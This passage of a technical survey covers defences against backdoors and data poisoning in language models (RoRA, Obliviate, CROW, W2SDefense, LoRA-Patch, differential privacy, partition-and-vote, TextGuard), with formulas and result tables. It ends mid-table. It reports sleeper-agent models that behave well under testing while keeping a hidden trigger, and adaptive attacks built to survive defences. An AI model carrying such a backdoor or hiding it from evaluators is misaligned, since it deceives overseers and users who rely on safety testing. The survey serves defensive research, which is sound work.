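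Training aimed at bad behaviour can also fail to remove a backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), gave language models dormant backdoors and then put the models through standard safety training. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. This makes sense if the provocations don't include the real trigger, because the model then only learns to behave well without it.

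Clean training alone causes some forgetting of a backdoor, so a removal method has to outperform clean training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes a suitable control for experiments on removing unknown triggers by unlearning known ones. Some of the models train on the same dataset without any triggered samples, which measures how much forgetting occurs without unlearning.

### Why LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

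LoRA usually preserves more of what the base model has learned, good or bad, than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on coding instructions scored 0.414 on a measure of their earlier abilities after full fine-tuning, and 0.509 after LoRA at rank 64. Forgetting depended on the rank, and when models were trained on mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods did equally well on the new task, but that some choices of α and the learning rate made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning.

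This fits with LoRA's modest resistance to new backdoors. A small update has less room to learn a trigger from poisoned data, which helps the defender. But it also overwrites little, which helps the attacker if the poison is already in the weights, because the old weights still determine most of the model's behaviour.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* that plain LoRA failed to remove a backdoor even when they raised the rank. Luong and Chen think the main problems are the update's size and direction.

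### How strong the update has to be

Luong and Chen work this out for a single linear classifier, which multiplies an input vector by a weight matrix to get one score per label. The poisoned matrix W stays frozen, and LoRA adds sΔW, where s is the scaling factor α/r. For a review with the trigger, the margin is the correct label's score minus the score of the attacker's label:

margin = (contribution of W) + s × (contribution of ΔW)

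The backdoor makes the contribution of W negative. The classifier gives the right answer if the contribution of ΔW is positive and s is large enough to outweigh the backdoor.

How large s must be depends on the strength of the two matrices. Let σ_pre and σ_Δ be the largest singular values of W and ΔW, meaning the most that each matrix can stretch an input vector. Three fractions describe how much of that strength goes into the margin:

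- ρ_bd is how strongly W favours the attacker's label when the trigger is present.
- ρ_cl is how strongly ΔW favours the correct label on the same review without the trigger.
- ρ_tr is how much adding the trigger can change ΔW's contribution.

The update's useful share is ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr. Apart from a constant factor, the margin is at least s·ρ_eff·σ_Δ − ρ_bd·σ_pre, which is positive whenever

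s > s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

For example, let ρ_bd be 0.5, ρ_cl 0.3 and ρ_tr 0.1, so that ρ_eff is 0.2, and let W be 20 times as strong as ΔW. Then s* = 0.5/0.2 × 20 = 50. LoRA with α = 16 and rank 8 has a scale of 2, so the update would have to be 25 times stronger to guarantee the right answer.

The proof assumes input vectors of length one and a ρ_eff above zero. It also requires ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, although the paper's assumption states it as a lower limit. Exceeding the threshold guarantees that the backdoor fails, but a backdoor may also fail well below it. The formula leaves out a language model's many layers and the nonlinear steps between them.

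Still, a simple experiment supports the general idea. Luong and Chen trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on a poisoned LLaMA model and then multiplied the finished update by larger and larger factors. The ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy also fell, because a strong enough update overrides everything in the base model, including what the task needs.

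### RoRA's three changes to LoRA

RoRA, short for regularized low-rank adaptation, is meant to lower this threshold and then raise the scale above it.

**Dropout on the frozen weights.** During training, RoRA randomly masks part of the base model's contribution, usually 10%, but none of the LoRA update's. The update then has to learn some of what the base model already does, which should raise ρ_cl. Luong and Chen argue that plain LoRA has too little to learn, because the model has already learned the task from the attacker's similar dataset. A poisoned BERT-large scored 86% on the CR customer reviews before any fine-tuning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the poisoned LLaMA started at only 51% on SST-2, about what guessing would give, and plain LoRA left its backdoor at 100% too.

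**An orthogonality penalty.** A singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, splits the frozen matrix into output directions U, input directions V and their strengths Σ. RoRA adds this term to the loss, with λ = 10:

λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

The penalty discourages the update BA from reusing the base model's directions, some of which may respond to the trigger, so it should lower ρ_tr. But if U and V contained every direction, it would only penalise the size of A and B, because rotating a matrix doesn't change its size. RoRA presumably uses only the leading directions, since the penalty wouldn't make sense otherwise.

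After training, RoRA rescales the update in the top three layers by s = σ_pre/σ_Δ, which makes it as strong as the frozen matrix. In the example, s becomes 20, which is below the 50 needed. For rescaling to be enough, dropout and the penalty would have to raise ρ_eff from 0.2 to above 0.5, and Luong and Chen expect them to raise it close to 1.

The table gives the ASR after clean fine-tuning with each method.

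| Model | Trigger | SST-2: full | SST-2: LoRA | SST-2: RoRA | CR: full | CR: LoRA | CR: RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% | 43.2% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| BERT-large | Sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 84.2% | 1.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | Word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% | 46.1% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | Sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% | 20.3% | 98.8% | 4.8% |
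| LLaMA | Word | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 11.9% | 90.2% | 100% | 10.2% |

RoRA beat full fine-tuning in every test but one, and its clean accuracy was at most about two points below LoRA's. RoRA was less effective on CoLA, where the attack success rate was between 5% and 30% for the word trigger. For the sentence trigger, it was still 60% with BERT-large and 75% with RoBERTa-large.

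The comparison is somewhat biased toward RoRA because its figures are the best of several runs, while those for full fine-tuning and plain LoRA come from an earlier study. The differences from LoRA are too large for this to explain, but a typical RoRA run could do noticeably worse than the figures in the table.

On SST-2 with LLaMA, most of the reduction in ASR came from dropout, which alone cut the sentence trigger's ASR from 100% to 12.8%. All three changes together cut it to 11.9%, while the orthogonality penalty alone left it at 98.4%. The combination mattered more with RoBERTa-large, where dropout alone left the sentence trigger's ASR at 65.7% and the full method left it at 17.1%.

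The dropout rate therefore matters, and the company would struggle to choose one because it would notice lost accuracy but not a surviving backdoor. A rate of 5% instead of 10% left LLaMA with an ASR of 54.1% for the word trigger. A rate of 30% lowered its clean accuracy to 88.6%.

A larger scale during training doesn't replace rescaling afterwards. When Luong and Chen raised α to 128 while training RoBERTa-large, the ASR rose to 69.2%. They also added RoRA to three variants of LoRA and describe the results as consistent, but the results with LLaMA were not. For the sentence trigger on CR, the ASR was still 94.4% with PiSSA and 89.2% with DoRA.

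### Strengthening the adapter and evening out attention

*Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) also strengthens the adapter relative to the base model, mainly to counter task-agnostic backdoors. An attacker who doesn't know what task a model will be used for can't choose a target label, so the trigger instead corrupts the internal vector that summarises the text, for example by forcing it towards a fixed value. A classifier that uses this vector will then probably give a wrong answer, whatever its task.

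Obliviate trains only the adapter, on clean data, with this loss:

L = L_task − λ_amp Σ‖W_p‖ + λ_reg Σ‖a_h‖

W_p stands for the adapter's weight matrices. They start out random and are trained on clean data, so they contain no backdoor. The minus sign rewards large adapter weights, which should reduce the backdoored base model's relative influence.

The last term concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token contributes to the summary vector. The list a_h holds one attention head's scores for all the tokens. Kim and colleagues observed that triggers received unusually high scores in backdoored models. Suppose a review has five tokens and the scores add up to 1. If each token gets 0.2, the length ‖a_h‖ is 0.45. If "mn" gets 0.9 and the others get 0.025 each, the length is 0.90. Penalising this length trains the model not to depend on any single token, which may also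 help against triggers that never appear in training.

The table shows the ASR with RoBERTa-base before and after adding Obliviate, averaged over three task-agnostic attacks. The test was demanding because Kim and colleagues tried six trigger words on each text and counted the attack as successful if any of them caused an error.

| Adapter type | SST-2 | AG News | HSOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapter | 83.7% → 4.2% | 91.7% → 1.6% | 99.0% → 3.4% |
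| LoRA | 83.6% → 7.7% | 91.8% → 3.0% | 87.5% → 4.4% |
| Prefix-tuning | 83.7% → 5.8% | 92.4% → 2.0% | 73.1% → 1.8% |

Obliviate worked with all three designs, though LoRA did slightly worse than the other two on every dataset. Clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points on average.

Ordinary backdoors with a target label gave more mixed results. On SST-2, the word trigger's attack success rate fell below 3% with every adapter type. With bottleneck adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning, the rate was still 31%, 34% and 43% for the syntactic trigger, and 15%, 22% and 17% for the style trigger. Evening out attention is a poor defence against triggers that don't depend on a single token. In LoRA, evening out attention alone left the style trigger's success rate at 99.1%, while larger adapter weights alone lowered it to 26.3%.

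Obliviate has a practical advantage over RoRA in how the defender picks its settings. Kim and colleagues use the largest values of λ_amp and λ_reg that lower clean accuracy on validation data by no more than two points. The film-review company could apply this rule without knowing the trigger or whether there is one. On unpoisoned base models, Obliviate lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points, so using it unnecessarily does little harm.

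The reward for large weights has no limit, so training never converges. Kim and colleagues stop after the usual number of epochs for each adapter type. They also tested an adaptive attack that enlarged the base model's weights and adjusted its attention to the triggers. Obliviate still kept the ASR between 5% and 11%, although with LoRA the attacker's changes had already lowered the ASR from 100% to 66%. All these models are about the size of BERT, and no one seems to have compared Obliviate with RoRA.

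### Keeping the layers consistent

A different approach is to train against an effect common to backdoors. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) measured how the internal vectors in Llama-2-7B change from one layer to the next. The vectors in consecutive layers of a clean model pointed in similar directions, but in a backdoored copy, inputs with the trigger caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers.

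The defender has no triggered inputs to train on, so CROW disturbs clean ones. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the model on clean text and compute the consistency loss, which is the average of 1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1}) over all tokens and layers. Here h_l is a token's vector at layer l.
2. Change every number in the input embeddings by a small amount ε, usually 0.1, in whichever direction increases this loss.
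3. Run the model on the disturbed embeddings and compute the consistency loss again.
4. Update the model to lower the ordinary language-modelling loss plus α times the consistency loss from step 3. This α is a weighting factor, unrelated to LoRA's, and 5.5 worked well in the coding tests.

CROW's theory treats a trigger as a small disturbance that grows as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers enlarges it by 10%, it ends up about 21 times as large (1.1³² ≈ 21). If no layer enlarges it, it stays small. But similar vectors in consecutive layers on the training inputs don't guarantee that the disturbance will stay small on every other input, so the theory explains why CROW might work but doesn't prove that it will.

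Min and colleagues planted backdoors in chat models with LoRA, using 500 poisoned instructions. They then trained each model on 100 clean instructions, again with LoRA, which took less than four minutes. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks.

| Model | Backdoor's effect | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Slanted sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
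| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Slanted sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Slanted sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

A few results were weaker than the averages. With Llama-2-13B, a composite trigger for refusals still had an ASR of 25%. With Llama-2-7B, a simple word trigger still had an ASR of 19.6%. Min and colleagues brought that below 3% by raising α by one, but a defender who couldn't measure the ASR wouldn't have known to do so.

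CROW did far worse in later tests by other teams. In Halloran and Bhatt's experiments, it lowered the average ASR by only six points. In *LoRA-Patch*, which shares an author with CROW, it lowered the average ASR only from 76.8% to 74.6% on Llama-3-8B and not at all on Mistral-7B.

The kind of backdoor may explain the difference. In both later tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. In CROW's original tests, the backdoors produced refusals, slanted answers or an unwanted line of code. Fine-tuning on clean instructions with helpful answers counters all three of these behaviors, but it doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't help against a backdoor that removes refusals. Consistency between layers may therefore contribute less to CROW's effect than the original results suggest.

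### Learning from a small clean teacher

The company may be unable to verify a large model but still trust a small one from its original developer. Zhao and colleagues use this in W2SDefense, where a clean BERT model guides a large poisoned one. They first fine-tune all of BERT's weights on clean task data, adding a layer that gives its output vector the same length as the large model's. They then freeze BERT and train a LoRA adapter in the large model, on the same data, with three losses:

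L = α·L_labels + β·L_predictions + γ·L_features

The first is the ordinary loss on the correct labels. The second penalises differences between the two models' predicted probabilities, and the third penalises the squared distance between their final internal vectors.

The table shows the ASR after plain LoRA on clean data and after W2SDefense.

| Dataset | Trigger | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
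| SST-2 | Word | 99.8% → 2.2% | 99.8% → 6.3% | 92.9% → 7.0% |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 99.9% → 9.8% | 90.2% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 10.9% |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 17.3% → 15.6% | 17.4% → 14.4% | 24.6% → 17.1% |
| AG News | Word | 83.6% → 7.1% | 98.0% → 9.3% | 98.5% → 6.8% |
| AG News | Sentence | 90.7% → 8.7% | 91.6% → 32.8% | 99.5% → 8.4% |
| AG News | Syntax | 94.8% → 37.6% | 95.2% → 46.8% | 77.6% → 16.4% |

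Plain LoRA already removed most of the syntactic backdoor on SST-2. W2SDefense did worst against the same type of trigger on AG News. Its clean accuracy stayed within about three points of plain LoRA's throughout.

Matching the internal vectors matters most. For the sentence trigger on SST-2, adding only the feature loss to ordinary training cut LLaMA3's ASR from 99.9% to 5.4%, while adding only the prediction loss left it at 84.3%. Qwen2.5 needed both losses, since its ASR was 32.6% with the feature loss alone and 10.9% with the full method.

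Zhao and colleagues use information theory to argue that this helps the model keep what is relevant to the correct output. Luong and Chen's account suggests a more concrete reason. LoRA has little to change when a poisoned model already does the task well, but copying another model's internal vectors requires a large change even when the model already predicts every label correctly. That larger update may be strong enough to outweigh the backdoor. Neither team measured the strength of W2SDefense's updates, which would test this explanation.

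For classification, the company could also deploy the teacher and discard the suspect model. In the experiments described earlier, BERT models usually scored 91% to 93% on SST-2, while the large models scored 94% to 97% after W2SDefense. Deploying the teacher would therefore lose a few points of accuracy but avoid the risk that part of the backdoor survives. A small classifier can't replace a text generator, but W2SDefense also worked on one generation task, summarising medical reports, where it cut Qwen2.5's ASR from 95.6% to 0.2%.

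*DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, reverses the usual teacher-student training. A copy of the poisoned model, the student, learns to disagree with the original, but only on inputs that a detector has flagged, so the method's success depends on the detector.

### Poisoned adapters on a clean base model

If the company trusts its base model and downloads someone else's adapter, the poison is in the adapter. *LoRAScan* (Obidov et al., 2026) points out that Obliviate addresses the reverse problem, in which the base model is poisoned. *LoRAScan*'s own method rejects inputs that seem to activate the backdoor. A company with enough clean data can avoid the problem by removing the adapter and training its own. Repairing the adapter is useful mainly when it contains skills that the company can't easily reproduce.

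In *LoRA-Patch*, further training on clean data did little to weaken the backdoor in poisoned adapters. Huo, Jiang and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and poisoned 5% of the data so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 76.8% before clean fine-tuning and 78.4% after.

Their own method adjusts the model's internal vectors while it runs and trains nothing. At each layer, they subtract the average vector for harmless prompts from the average vector for harmful ones. The difference is the direction associated with refusing. Let b be this direction in the trusted base model and c the direction with the adapter attached, both scaled to length one. The patch then changes each vector h in the last eight layers to

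h + 1.1b + 0.6ô

where ô is the part of c at right angles to b, also scaled to length one. For example, if b = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8), then ô = (0, 1) and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6). The main push is towards the base model's refusals, and the smaller one adapts it to the way the adapter has changed the model.

The patch lowered the ASR, averaged over five attacks, from 76.8% to 39.0% on Llama-3-8B, from 73.7% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78.2% to 50.1% on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on the word problems fell by one to two points. The patch worked less well with adapters trained on common-sense questions, where Mistral-7B's ASR fell only from 78.6% to 71.1%. The results also depend heavily on which layers are patched, and applying the patch to the middle layers reduced accuracy to zero.

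The patch suits this type of backdoor because the attacks and the patch both affect refusals. Poisoned adapters shifted the refusal direction more than a clean adapter did, but learning to comply with harmful requests may cause that shift even without a trigger. A backdoor that mislabels film reviews might not shift that direction, and strengthening refusals wouldn't correct the labels.

Attackers can also train adapters to resist the patch. Huo and colleagues added a penalty that kept the poisoned adapter's refusal directions close to the base model's. On Llama-3-8B, the patch removed an average of 56% of the ASR for adapters trained without the penalty and 22% for those trained with it. For the simple word trigger, the penalty raised the ASR after patching from 21.2% to 60.6% without noticeably changing the adapter's accuracy on word problems.

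## Training methods with a provable limit on the attacker

Most of the defences described so far rely on something that known backdoors have in common, and a new backdoor may lack it. Two approaches have provable guarantees that hold for any trigger. Differentially private training limits how much each example can change the model. Partition-and-vote training trains many models on separate parts of the data, so each example can affect only one of them. Both guarantees weaken as the attacker poisons more examples.

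### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Researchers developed differential privacy to keep a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. A record that barely affects the model can't reveal much, and for the same reason a single poisoned record can't do much harm. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of each example separately, and shorten it to length c if it is longer.
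2. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate, and divide by the number of examples.
3. Update the weights with the result.

Suppose c is 1, a poisoned review has the gradient (3, 4), and a clean one has (0.3, 0.4). Their lengths are 5 and 0.5, so the poisoned review would have ten times as much influence without clipping. Clipping shortens its gradient to (0.6, 0.8), so it has only twice as much influence as the clean one.

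Let A be the training procedure, D and D′ any two datasets that differ in one example, and S any set of models. Training is differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. S can be any bad outcome, such as the set of all models that classify a certain positive review as negative when it contains "cf".

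Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended this to k poisoned examples by changing the clean dataset one example at a time. If P₀ is the probability of the bad outcome with clean data and P_k its probability after k changes, then

P_k ≤ e^ε P_{k−1} ≤ e^(2ε) P_{k−2} ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) P₀

With ε = 0.5 and a bad outcome that has a 1% chance on clean data, four poisoned examples can raise the chance to at most e² × 1% = 7.4%. With ten, the formula gives e⁵ × 1% = 148%, which is useless as a limit because no probability exceeds 100%. Applying the same argument to the good outcome limits the chance of the bad one to 99.3%, which is only slightly better. The DP-SGD guarantee also includes a small extra probability δ, but with δ = 0.00001 this would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the 7.4%.

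The bound also applies to the expected ASR. Suppose the film-review company trains with ε = 0.5 and its model would have an ASR of 7% without poison. Four poisoned reviews could raise the expected ASR to at most 52%, but with six, the bound no longer rules out 98%. Ruling out 98% for the attacker's 500 reviews would require an ε of about 0.005. Privacy studies of language models typically use values between 0.1 and 100.

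### More protection than the bound promises

In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested clipping and noise on three kinds of text classifier. The trigger was the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a text. They poisoned 100 of the 25,000 film reviews in IMDB, 500 of the 560,000 encyclopedia entries in DBPedia, and 25 of the 5,452 questions in TREC. The table gives their results for BERT with clipping alone or noise alone. Each ASR in the table is the measured rate minus the error rate on the same texts without the trigger, so a few values are slightly negative.

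| Setting | IMDB: accuracy | IMDB: ASR | DBPedia: accuracy | DBPedia: ASR | TREC: accuracy | TREC: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.2% | 90.7% | 95.6% | 75.0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Clipping, c = 0.0001 | 87.4% | 50.1% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Clipping, c = 0.00001 | 84.8% | −0.9% | 99.2% | −0.2% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Noise, σ = 0.005 | 87.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
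| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 86.4% | 4.3% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 96.2% | 100% |

On IMDB and DBPedia, the right setting almost eliminated the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. The proof doesn't account for this result, because clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, and against 100 or 500 poisoned examples the bound would be vacuous at any usual ε.

A defender would have trouble finding the right setting. On DBPedia, tightening the clipping threshold from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lowered the ASR from 99.4% to zero and changed accuracy by 0.1 points. On TREC, whose questions average 11 words, no setting in the table helped, though much stronger clipping and noise together lowered the ASR to 30.8% and accuracy to 87.4%. Private training was also slower. With strong clipping, the models needed an average of 28.7 epochs instead of 8.9.

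Clipping probably explains much of the protection. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, so clipping affects them more. In plain gradient descent, tight clipping also shortens every step, so some of the protection may come from what amounts to a low learning rate, as in moderate fitting.

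Hong and colleagues also found that clipping fails when there are several poisoned examples. In their experiments on images and shopping records, the attacker tried to make the model misclassify one particular input without using a trigger. On the shopping records, clipping cut the success rate of a single poisoned example from 46.6% to 9.3%. When the attacker could use several, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping level, although it needed about five examples instead of one. Adding strong noise reduced the success rate to 7.1% but also reduced the model's accuracy by three-quarters.

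In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue that privacy itself is not the defence. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, using a private method that adds noise without clipping gradients, and poisoned it with five mislabelled copies of one test image. They then measured how much higher the loss on that image was than for an ordinary model trained on clean data. This increase was typically 9 to 27 times as large for the poisoned private model as for an ordinary poisoned model, and it grew with stronger privacy. Clipping without noise did better, but even at its best setting it beat ordinary training for only 60% of the images.

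This doesn't contradict the bound, which compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. If noise has already made the clean private model bad at recognising an image, the poison doesn't have to change much. Poisoning and privacy did the most harm to the same images.

### The cost of noise in larger models

Recent experiments on larger models mostly concern privacy, but they indicate how private training affects usefulness and training time. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), private fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a maths test from 14.0 to 4.6 even at ε = 100, a guarantee far too weak to limit poisoning. In *LoRA-Leak* (2025), private training of LoRA adapters on Llama-2 took 7 to 31 times as long as ordinary training and made the model considerably less useful. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning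 LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) reports a good balance between privacy and usefulness for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but severe losses for prefix-tuning.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) includes a poisoning attack. Several parties jointly train a model to answer medical questions, and the attacker runs the server that combines their updates. Training stayed stable only with noise up to σ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the amount that worked for BERT on film reviews. The attack success rate remained high and the answers got worse. A malicious server is a stronger attacker than someone who only contributes data, so the attack success rate is weak evidence about the film-review company's case. The limit on noise is more relevant to that case, because noise that light gives no useful guarantee against any attacker.

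### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The partition-and-vote method needs no noise. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a version in which the defender splits the training examples into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and uses the answer that most of the models give. A hash function turns each example into a fixed number that determines its part, so an added example goes into one part and doesn't move any other example.

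Suppose the company splits its 10,000 reviews into 100 parts, and 70 of the resulting models call a new review positive while 30 call it negative. The proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model. Turning a positive vote negative cuts the lead of 40 by two. An attacker who controls 19 models can only bring the vote to 51 to 49, so the answer stays positive, but one who controls 20 can force a tie. In general, an answer is safe from k poisoned examples if its lead is at least 2k + 1.

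*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The models vote on the review with "cf" in it, and the winning answer's lead shows how many poisoned examples it would take to change that answer.

However, each part must contain enough data to learn the task. The company's attacker has poisoned 500 reviews, and if they are spread at random, on average fewer than one of the 100 parts will be free of poison. A guarantee against 500 poisoned reviews requires at least 1,001 models, which would leave each with about ten reviews to train on. Levine and Feizi guaranteed at least half of their test answers against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which is much harder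 to learn.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If this is true, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Pre-training would also help, because a model that can learn to judge film reviews from 50 examples lets the dataset be split into twice as many parts as one that needs 100.

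### TextGuard: splitting the words instead of the examples

Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, avoid this limit by dividing up the words of each text. A hash function assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of m groups, and the same word always goes to the same group. With three groups, the review "The story drags a little, but cf the cast is wonderful" might become:

- Group 1: drags, but, cf, is
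- Group 2: the, the, little, wonderful
- Group 3: story, a, cast

Each group's words keep the label of the whole review, and the defender trains one classifier on each group. The word "cf" reaches only the first classifier, however many reviews the attacker has poisoned. The defender splits each new review the same way and takes a majority vote of the classifiers. The words in each group are in a fixed order unrelated to the original sentence, so an attacker gains nothing by rearranging them.

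A trigger of t different words can reach at most t groups, so an answer is safe if t is at most half its lead. For example, with seven groups and a vote of 6 to 1, the lead is 5, so no trigger of one or two words can change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the ensemble's answer is correct and provably safe from any trigger up to a given length.

The table shows certified accuracy for a one-word trigger at a 10% poison ratio, measured on texts outside the attacker's target class. For BERT with no defence and BERT with TextGuard, it also shows the ASR that Pei and colleagues measured for three actual attacks and the clean accuracy averaged over those attacks.

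| Dataset | Certified accuracy | ASR: word | ASR: sentence | ASR: syntax | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.2% | 15.7% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 90.9% → 89.4% |
| HSOL | 60.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 44.2% | 95.5% → 91.2% |
| AG News | 75.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 33.0% | 94.5% → 91.6% |

Splitting by example gave a certified accuracy of zero on all three datasets at this poison ratio. With TextGuard, the number of poisoned examples matters only because their labels are wrong. On SST-2, raising the poison ratio from 1% to 10% lowered its certified accuracy from 39.0% to 36.2%.

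Still, 36.2% is a weak guarantee for a task with two labels. Each classifier sees only a fraction of the words, and group 3 in the example above contains nothing about whether the film is good. More groups would protect against longer triggers but leave each classifier with even fewer words. On HSOL with seven groups, certified accuracy was 56.2% for one trigger word, 32.2% for two and 12.3% for three. Four words can defeat the guarantee completely, and the sentence trigger in these tests has five. The guarantee also doesn't cover style triggers, which can't be reduced to a short list of words.

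The measured results look much better partly because they come from a version of TextGuard that the proof doesn't cover. In that version, the classifiers vote on the whole review in its original order, and training confines a word to one group only if it looks like a possible trigger. When Pei and colleagues went back to splitting and reordering the text on HSOL, clean accuracy fell to about 82% and the ASR rose to 78.3% for the sentence trigger and 87.4% for the syntactic trigger. A defender therefore can't have both the guarantee and the low ASRs in the table.

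As a practical defence, the unproven version compares well with moderate fitting, which had an ASR of 91.7% for the sentence trigger in the same tests on SST-2. But the unproven version also had trouble with the syntactic trigger. This trigger paraphrases the text, which changes many words, while the proof assumes the attacker only rearranges the text and inserts words from a short list.

### What a vote over free text would mean

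Voting works when there are few possible answers. If 20 models each write a paragraph, they will probably produce 20 different paragraphs with one vote each, even if all of them give the same advice. The models could instead vote on one token at a time, but each token depends on the ones before it, so an attacker who changes the first token also changes the text that every later vote depends on.

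Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify each token in turn, so a passage is only as safe as its least certain token. They also point out that most changes in wording are harmless, so a defender may care more about whether an attacker can produce one particular harmful output, which usually takes more poison. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for A, 35 for B and 5 for a harmful token. An attacker who controls 13 of the models can make B win, but needs 29 to make the harmful token win, because it has to overtake both A and B.

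In their largest experiment, they split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing among software tools into 500 parts and trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. They certified that, for the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool, which is close to the maximum possible when 500 adapters vote. Without any attack, the agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning.

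Adapters make such an ensemble fairly quick to train, and all 500 took less than two hours on one GPU. But an answer then took 150 seconds on a single GPU instead of 0.3, and avoiding the delay would take hundreds of GPUs working in parallel. Training adapters only on the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median number of poisoned examples to 163.

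Free text was much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences about chatbot answers into 20 parts and trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on them. With a plain vote among the models, the proof covered about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. Ruling out a specific harmful answer was easier. That proof covered 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and 8 to 9 tokens against nine.

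As with differential privacy, the measured protection was much stronger than the proof guarantees. In one test, an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the model mention a chosen name. For "Tesla", the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the ensemble, even though every part of the data must have contained poison. One likely reason is that each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and an attack's success depends largely on their number. Most of the models would also have to insert the name at the same point in the answer. Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

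Partition and vote is not yet practical for pretraining. A guarantee against the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor would require at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the corpus, and all of them would have to run for every token. Fine-tuning adapters is more realistic, but the adapters would all share the same base model. If that model already contains a backdoor, every adapted model may give the attacker's answer, and the vote would certify it.

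## What robust training costs on clean inputs

Provable guarantees require noise, hundreds of models or split-up text, any of which can lower accuracy by many points. The other defences seem to lower accuracy less, and some seem to improve it. The table shows results for one or two models from each method's own paper, all on SST-2 film reviews with a rare-word trigger. The figures come from Zhu and colleagues for moderate fitting, Wu and colleagues for MuScleLoRA, Liu and colleagues for DPoE, Zhao and colleagues for P2P, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* for RoRA, and Kim and colleagues for Obliviate.

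| Method | Model | Where the poison is | ASR | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fitting (bottleneck 32 → 4) | RoBERTa-base | Training data | 97.15% → 8.11% | 94.51% → 93.68% | −0.83 |
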